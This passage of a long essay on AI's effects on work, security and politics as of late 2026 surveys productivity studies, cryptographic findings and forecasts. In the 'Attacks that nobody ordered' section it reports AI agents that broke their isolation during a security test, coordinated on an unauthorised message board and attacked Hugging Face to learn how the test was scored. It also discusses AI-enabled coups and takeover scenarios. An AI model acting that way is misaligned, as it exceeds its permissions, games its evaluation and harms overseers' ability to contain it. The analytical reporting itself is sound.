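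The programmers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them, including the Danish one.

The result applies to people who knew their projects extremely well and used models that are now old. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but in February it reported that many programmers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR 2026). The people who gained most from AI were probably the ones who refused, so the trial would understate the benefit.

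In a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, AI sped programmers up by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten a lot (TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*). METR thought programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Anthropic's staff, who have access to much better models, informally report a twelvefold speedup.

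The refusals show that within three years of ChatGPT's release, some programmers had changed how they worked so much that they would turn down paid work rather than go back.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which randomly gave some of about 7,000 office workers at 66 firms an AI assistant built into their email and document software. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of work people did.

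### Where the saved time goes

The two hours saved each week are about 5% of a full-time job, but they don't appear in workers' output or pay. One reason is that people fill the time. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks.

Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. Among users whose employers promoted chatbots, about 17% had taken on entirely new work. Over a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or making sure AI was used legally and ethically. These checks may be worth doing, but they take up time that AI had saved.

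Bottlenecks are another reason. According to Dubach, writing code is only 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. The rest includes finding out what customers want, reviewing and testing. If programmers wrote code twice as fast and nothing else changed, the whole job would go about 14% to 21% faster. If the code appeared instantly, it would go 33% to 54% faster. AI can also help with testing and review, so these limits will loosen, but a firm that has only sped up the coding is unlikely to produce twice as much software.

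When people work faster, measured productivity doesn't rise until their firm sells more or pays for fewer hours. If an accountant finishes a client's tax return by lunchtime and spends the afternoon tidying her files, her firm's measured productivity stays the same. So does her pay, unless she can show her employer the time she saved or get a better offer elsewhere. Statisticians often value the output of schools and government offices by what it costs to produce, so a better lesson that costs the same doesn't raise measured output.

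The economist Jason Furman estimates that American output per hour has grown by about 2.8% a year since 2023, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*. It grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022.

AI could have contributed to this acceleration, but probably less than the timing suggests. If a quarter of workers use AI, each saves 5% of their time, and all the saved time goes into producing something the firm can sell, output per hour rises by about 1.3%. Over three years, that is about 0.4 percentage points a year, or half of the acceleration. Most workers in the trials and surveys did not turn all their saved time into extra output, so the contribution from office use was probably smaller. It could grow quickly as more people use AI for longer tasks.

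### Software, building sites, care and schools

These averages combine industries that have little in common. Software is at one extreme, because the work consists of text and a computer can test much of the result. Young software developers were among the workers whose employment fell most in the first version of the Stanford study. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, Thompson contrasted them with home health aides, whose employment held steady or grew.

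Language models can do few of the tasks in construction, and employment there depends heavily on interest rates, because people borrow to build. If a bricklayer loses his job in 2026, the cause is probably high mortgage rates rather than AI. AI could even create work for him for a while, because data centres have to be built.

Health care has kept adding jobs, including 17,000 in November 2026, when the country as a whole lost 6,000. Patients still need people to lift them out of bed, and there are more patients as populations age. If AI makes software cheap while care still needs as many people as before, households and governments will spend a growing share of their money on care, as Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links would predict.

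AI can change the work of people who don't use it. About 10% of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from watching for and responding to their pupils' use of it. Their hours and pay still looked the same in the official records.

Exposure follows education less closely than these examples suggest. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks often have no degree, and AI can do much of their work. In occupations with few graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed workers up to the age of 30 fell behind, perhaps because experience protects them less than it protects graduates.

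### Old data about new models

All of these figures describe AI that is older than what people can buy today, in December 2026. The Danish pay records end in December 2024 and the time diaries in December 2025. The first METR trial used models from early 2025. The ADP records end in June 2026, before AI's largest successes in mathematics, and most of the hiring decisions in them reflect what managers thought of earlier models. METR has found that Anthropic's internal models are improving about twice as fast as before, but no labour survey covers unreleased models.

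The stability of these statistics is good evidence that firms responded slowly to the AI of 2023 to 2025, but much weaker evidence about how they will respond to the models of late 2026, which can do longer and more varied work. If those models displace workers quickly, weekly unemployment claims and payroll records should show it within months. Studies that can separate AI from other causes will take a year or two longer.

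A fast change can also be too small to show up in national statistics. Two such changes in 2026 affected people who make screen or audio entertainment.

### Streaming music and old video games

The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks drew only 1% to 3% of streams, although on peak days they made up more than half of all uploads. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, which usually means software plays a song repeatedly to collect royalties. If that share still holds, real people listening to AI music account for well under 1% of Deezer's streams.

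Making a song became almost free, but people's listening time did not grow. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so their low share of listening partly reflects the company's choice. A service that promoted cheap AI music to save on royalties might see a much larger share, and musicians would earn less.

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games had less protection. A finished game contains machine instructions, and volunteers used to spend years writing human-readable code that would produce exactly the same instructions. The task suits AI agents well because a computer can compare each attempt with the original, as TechSpot explained in *Decompilation on Steroids*. By October 2026, AI was doing much of this work. On 15 October, decomp.dev, a site where the hobbyists followed one another's progress, announced that it was closing. Its operators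 said AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media.

Players gained because more old games can now run on new machines. The volunteers lost a hobby, and there was no employer, regulator or customer to slow their switch to the new tools. Official statistics will show none of this. If a former volunteer now spends his evenings playing the finished game, the time-use survey will count the same minutes of leisure computing as before.

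## Security and government: effects that do not wait for wide adoption

Pay, employment and working hours change slowly because millions of people and firms have to act first. But a single attacker can carry out a break-in, and a government can benefit from a discovery it shares with nobody. The conditions people live under therefore depend less on the number of AI users than on what the most capable users can do.

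### One broken link

Charles Jones warned that weak links may bring the dangers of AI before its benefits, because someone who damages a single link in a chain can do enormous harm. His example is a criminal who uses an AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The weak-links formula gives an idea of how lopsided this is. With σ = 0.5, an unlimited free supply of a task that makes up 1% of costs raises output by about 1%. If the supply of that task instead falls to a hundredth of its normal level, output becomes

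1 / (0.99 + 0.01/0.01) ≈ 0.50

The economy would lose half of what it produces. Real losses are usually much smaller, because firms keep stocks, find substitutes and repair the damage.

In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days, and thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel. The attack on one company disrupted daily life for drivers who had not adopted any new technology, though AI played no known part in it.

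Attackers have bottlenecks too. A thief who gets into a bank still has to move the money somewhere the police can't reach, and someone with the design of a dangerous virus still has to make it. Some benefits also need only one actor. Apple or Google, for example, can fix a flaw in hundreds of millions of phones with a single update. Jones's argument is strongest where an attacker needs only a computer and the defence depends on thousands of separate organisations.

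### A lead that rivals can't match

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The argument that AI could provide one starts from the feedback loop in AI research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If AI made research ten times as fast in the leading country before its rival got the same speedup, those 90 days would yield about two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A government that directed this research at code-breaking, drones and missile defence might make its rival's weapons obsolete, even if no household used AI.

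The main objection is that military power has weak links too. A country that designs a perfect interceptor must still test it and build thousands. Any defence against nuclear weapons must also be extremely reliable. If a rival launches 1,000 warheads and the new system stops 99% of them, ten still arrive. Even a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union.

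This objection is weaker for software, since a government can copy a hacking tool or a propaganda system without building a factory. It also depends on rivals waiting. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to such a lead, and hoped that this threat would deter everyone from racing. If it didn't, governments could attack each other's data centres before any of them gained an advantage.

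A small group could also use AI to take power within its own country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but commanders did not carry out the planned assault on the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An AI that replaced soldiers and officials might obey one leader without question. Someone might also train a hidden loyalty into it, or a few people might keep the most capable models for themselves.

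This would require AI to replace many people in an army or a ministry, but not to spread through the whole economy. Anyone who tried it would also need chips, electricity and, at least at first, a state that didn't intervene. The argument is about systems more capable and more widely trusted than those of 2026. It is most worrying for countries where courts and legislatures are already weak.

The scholar James O'Sullivan (2025) argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that developers who warn of catastrophe already gain power by presenting themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that brings them money, light regulation and control over important decisions. He also argued that the warnings draw attention away from harms people suffer now, such as the automated surveillance of warehouse workers. The events of 2026 make it harder to treat the dangers as theoretical, but they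 also strengthen his point about control, because a few companies decided what to test and knew the results long before anyone else.

### HAWK and PHP

In July 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a weakness that halves the effective strength of keys in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. An international team designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for an American standard and had already survived two years of expert review. Finding the weakness took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*.

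Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work an attacker has to do. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore cuts that work by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

No one outside cryptography had to do anything, because no service depended on HAWK. In the same project, Claude also worked on AES, the cipher that protects most stored files and web traffic. It improved the best known attack on a shortened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The shortened version scrambles data seven times, while the full cipher does so at least ten times. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both results as substantial advances that did not affect any system in use.

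An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web, security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would act faster than website owners. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

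By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days is a short time, and a careful intruder can stay hidden for months. Still, the outcome was much better than many people had feared, and for most households the emergency meant only some trouble reaching a few websites.

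### Attacks that nobody ordered

In both of those cases, people were looking for flaws and reported what they found. But in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being asked to. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a security test, had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

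A month later, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also reported that this and other breaches had led some technology and government leaders to call again for curbs on AI. The AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, cites further incidents from its own testing and from testing at Anthropic and Meta in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

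In December the AI Security Institute published a test of how well AI can attack a computer network when asked to. Its staff had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's design had passed a security review, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest OpenAI model, took over the network in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

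The institute put the median cost at $168, so a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 such attempts. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. The speed of this progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

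The test made the attack easier than it would be against a large bank. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security staff were watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model extra access at the start. OpenAI also restricts public use. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced Astra's release in September, it rated the model's cybersecurity abilities "critical" and initially reserved the most powerful ones for trusted testers.

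But many dentists, schools and town councils have no security staff watching their networks either, so the absence of defenders in the test is fairly realistic for them. Their networks are probably less secure than Zero Energy. They depend mainly on criminals not getting hold of an equally capable model without its safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

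### The dispute over cryptography

Cryptography caused the biggest political reaction of the year, though nobody has reported an attack. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact exchange secrets, and it protects online banking, private messages and software updates. Most of it relies on RSA or elliptic curves. The United States has also approved newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

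According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the American government in the summer of 2026 that their models were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They reported this to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles eavesdropping and code-breaking, and to a federal centre that sets standards for AI.

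On 2 December, the NSA publicly told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that the agency cited recent discoveries by leading AI companies. Neither the agency nor the companies said which systems were weak. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

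In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

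Officials tried to warn network operators without frightening everyone else. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes one official: "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." Owners of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, had already seen its price plunge. Most other people had no reason to change their habits, and many will get the new cryptography through ordinary phone updates.

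The replacements are not certain to be secure. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards, which it says is unrelated to the secret weaknesses. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical, but *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident that the mathematics behind these standards will hold up over the long run. Organisations may therefore have to replace their cryptography more than once, and Otto's sources recommend building systems that make this easy.

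### Who may look for weaknesses?

The government also asked the companies to stop looking for such weaknesses, at least temporarily. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied, and the statement of 5 December does not mention a pause.

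According to Geo News, the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography, and whether to claim the right to see any important finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions, because code-breaking is a huge national security issue.

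A reasonable argument for a pause is that the research is dangerous if the companies can't keep it secret. Everyone who relies on a broken system needs years to replace it, but a thief who learns of the weakness could exploit it much sooner. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and build on it.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would simply do the research that Americans could not, and that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI cited a similar argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in their statement. The two companies' own findings support it, since they discovered weaknesses separately within months of each other. A Reuters source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. If Chinese models are 90 days behind, that is about two-thirds of the lead.

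Withholding the details of a weakness to give owners time to replace a system is easier to justify than stopping the search for weaknesses, which would leave owners unsure which systems to replace first. But secrecy helps only if the companies can guard what they find. Many of the people who design and test the world's cryptography are not American, and one source warned that the government could end up barring foreign cryptographers from seeing their own work.

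The dispute also revealed a change in who controls AI. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thought the government's handling of the encryption problem was smart. That handling may well have made people safer. But no court can review a decision that nobody outside the government and one company knows about, and voters can't punish a bad one. The government has gained power over a major industry in a way that people can't easily contest, so conditions have already changed in at least this respect.

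### The Accord, the states and the courts

One public part of the political response is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the leading AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the accord's title sounds more dramatic than it is.

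The White House said on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines are short, but the commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them mainly risks its reputation and its relations with the government.

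Several states have passed binding laws. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, but only from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

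New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers and far less for the others. A fine that small is unlikely to change a decision worth billions. The duty to report incidents may matter more. Companies told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses months before the public heard, and incident reports would at least give more than one authority the chance to react.

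On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' own warnings about the danger, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Those laws mostly deal with deceptive advertising and unfair competition, so using them to halt AI development would be a stretch.

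California sued OpenAI four days later, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Its case is narrower because a judge can decide it without ruling on whether anyone should build advanced AI. If the state wins, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its agents better.

### Do people vote on AI?

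Many Americans were worried about AI well before the events of 2026. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found in the same year that 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Neither survey measured whether these opinions would decide people's votes.

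Elections give some evidence about voters' behaviour. In November 2025 voters in Georgia replaced two Republican members of the commission that regulates electricity prices. Both lost by wide margins after a campaign about rising bills, in which data centres were an issue. The AI industry also began to treat elections as a risk. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light AI regulation.

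The Georgia result suggests that AI first becomes a voting issue through household bills. People see an electricity bill every month, but few would know that a signature scheme had failed. This may explain why governments reacted to the security findings faster than voters did. It also means that the public's level of concern is a poor measure of how serious those findings are.

### Did the defences work?

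Security teams and governments changed their plans within weeks or even days in 2026, while most households went on as before. The most hopeful explanation is that society has become good at absorbing such shocks. People who wanted to fix the flaws in HAWK and PHP found them before criminals are known to have done so. Replacements for RSA and elliptic curves existed before anyone outside the companies knew of the new weaknesses. Earlier in 2026, an executive order had moved the federal deadline for adopting these replacements from 2035 to 2030.

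The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes. The world is choosing new standards anyway, and it is better to discover a bad one now than after banks have installed it. Similarly, if developers use AI to find and fix the old flaws in a program, attackers have fewer left to discover. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that an August letter from AI companies and others called this period a "defenders' window". This advantage lasts only while the companies with the best models want to help defenders and keep those models from being stolen.

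Although slow adoption protects people's routines from sudden change, it weakens this optimistic view because it also slows the defence. PHP's maintainers can publish a repair in a day, but every website owner still has to install it, and attackers can target the sites that don't yet have it. AI can help here too by finding outdated software and testing the repair, but a small hospital may still put off an update because it can't risk shutting down its systems for an afternoon.

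### How much was luck?

Luck better explains the limited harm in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not prevented the attack, and the harm was limited partly because the agents were only trying to get information about a test. The AI Security Institute later found that, in simulations with some safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

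The timing of the HAWK discovery was also lucky. If Claude had found the weakness several years later, after companies had built HAWK into cars, cash machines and identity cards, they could not have withdrawn it in a day. It was also not certain that the first people to find weaknesses in the internet's cryptography would report them, since a criminal group or a hostile intelligence service would have had good reason to keep them secret.

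We can't judge how dangerous such incidents are from a few harmless ones. If each had a one in ten chance of doing great damage, independently of the others, five in a row would still pass without great damage 59% of the time, and 20 would do so 12% of the time. The record of 2026 is therefore evidence against the view that nearly every such incident ends in disaster, but it is compatible with a risk that no airline or power station would accept.

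### Effects still to come

Some of the harm may already be under way. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can decrypt it. Even large-scale collection could go unnoticed at the time. A medical record or diplomatic cable copied in 2026 could become readable in 2032, and upgrading the owner's encryption later wouldn't protect the stolen copy.

The dates for replacing old cryptography also leave a long gap. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish in the first half of 2027, Google in 2029 and the federal government in 2030. If a rival reached the American companies' present abilities after 90 days, it would have about three years to attack federal systems that had not yet replaced their old cryptography. An attack might at first need so much computing power that only a large state or company could afford it, which would protect ordinary people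 for a while. But computing gets cheaper, and attacks on a weakened system usually improve.

Security agencies expect the delay for ordinary hacking to be shorter. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August more than 100 companies repeated the warning and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Many of those companies sell security products or AI, so they gain if customers are alarmed, but the British test independently supports their warning, at least about the models' abilities.

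The three explanations fit different cases. PHP's maintainers and users responded well, OpenAI was lucky with Hugging Face, and the danger from weakened cryptography mostly lies ahead. The harm from it will depend on whether old systems are updated or retired before attackers can break them. Phones and browsers will be easy to fix because a few companies update them automatically. Equipment that nobody can update will be the hardest to deal with, and the NSA has told operators to decide now what to do about it. A hospital scanner or a water pump's controller can stay in service for 15 years, and its owner may not know what cryptography it uses.

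## What economists, forecasters and bond markets expect

Nothing observed so far shows how people will be living in 2041, so we have to rely on forecasts. The most useful ones for this question assume very capable AI and predict what would happen to ordinary life.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put this question to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

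### Growth and work if AI advances rapidly

Respondents considered three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. But respondents were told that regulation, social norms and technical difficulties could delay the use of these abilities. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

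Taking all possibilities into account, the median economist expected American GDP to grow by an average of 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. If AI advanced rapidly, the median economist expected 3.3% in the first period and 3.5% in the second. The economists' median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for the later period were 1% and 7%. The table compares the forecasts for around 2050.

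| United States | Recent value | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Share of output going to workers | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

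So the economists expect research to change much more than daily life. Growth of 3.5% would be slightly below the American average for 1951 to 1973. The fall in the share of adults who work or want to would be a bigger change, and Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the lost jobs to AI. Yet the economists expect Americans' average life satisfaction to fall only from 6.7 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

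Typical households would get little of the extra output. At these growth rates, the economy would be about 2.3 times its present size by 2050, while median household income would be only 24% higher than in 2023. Respondents answered each question separately, so their median answers may not describe one consistent future.

Economists most often justified their modest growth forecasts by pointing to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. That is a good reason to expect modest growth by 2030 but a weaker reason to expect it by 2050. If robots were as cheap and reliable as people in 2030, employers would have 20 years to start using them. The rapid scenario also involves far more automation than the 13% of tasks at which growth explodes in the model by Davidson and colleagues. Basil Halperin co-wrote both that model and the survey. Most of the economists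 either reject such models or did not fully work through the scenario's assumptions.

The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for the rapid scenario and found about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050. The survey is also limited, because only two of the 69 economists came from the group it classed as well known, and all 69 answered before the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026.

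Those breakthroughs might not have changed the economic forecasts much. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about whether it would arrive. If so, better AI models alone won't settle the dispute.

### Forecasts of discoveries

The Forecasting Research Institute, which took part in that survey, also questions a standing panel about AI every month. Its *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that carried a million-dollar prize. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The middle half of experts' estimates for 2030 ranged from 10% to 50%.

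AI solved two of these problems within 15 months of the survey, Navier–Stokes in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November. The official answer for 2027 will still almost certainly be no, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication before doing so.

Superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%, as he explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His 40% for 2030 was twice the median. He relied most on an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although OpenAI found the solution first.

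The two-year rule explains some of the panel's caution, but many of the doubters also underestimated current AI, writing that it could not develop the new concepts such problems need. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI to solve one of the problems independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median date was December 2035.

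The panel's forecasts for medicine have held up better. The median expert expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040. No such drug had full approval by October 2026, so the low early figures look reasonable.

By the spring of 2026 the panel expected AI to matter more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave an average 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, and another 35% that it would be larger still, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. 68% of them expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, a change that time-use diaries would not show.

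### A scenario of fast change

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the most detailed story of rapid change. It predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI mainly to speed up AI research.

In late 2026 junior programmers struggle to find work and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and in March the company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The public gets a cheaper version in July, and firms almost stop hiring programmers. By September AI is better than people at AI research. In October a leaked memo reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers, which causes a public outcry and brings in government overseers.

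The story then splits into two endings. If the company races on, AI gains control of a fast-growing robot economy and kills nearly everyone in 2030. If it slows down, it builds safer systems and people become rich, but a small committee holds enormous power. Life changes beyond recognition in both endings. But until the summer of 2027, most people live much as before, even though AI has already overtaken the best programmers. Even in this scenario, advanced AI research and ordinary routines coexist for several months.

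### How the scenario compares with events

AI Futures Project graded its scenario's first predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The table adds a later figure for the longest software task that AI completes with 80% success. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* or its model | What happened |
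|---|---|---|
| Score on a standard programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Its lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Longest software task, end of 2026 | About 3 working weeks | 3 hours 6 minutes (May 2026) |

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have changed their forecasts several times, moving to later dates during 2025 and then starting to return to earlier ones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

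The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which meant actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Under their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

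These measures are hard to reconcile. If the length of the longest task doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of 2026, a tenth of what the scenario's model predicted. The revision therefore depends heavily on METR's estimate for a single company. If new training methods caused much of the speedup at that company, 2027 is probably too early. Lifland and colleagues also want companies to pause or slow the most advanced AI development, so like Altman they have an interest in what the public expects.

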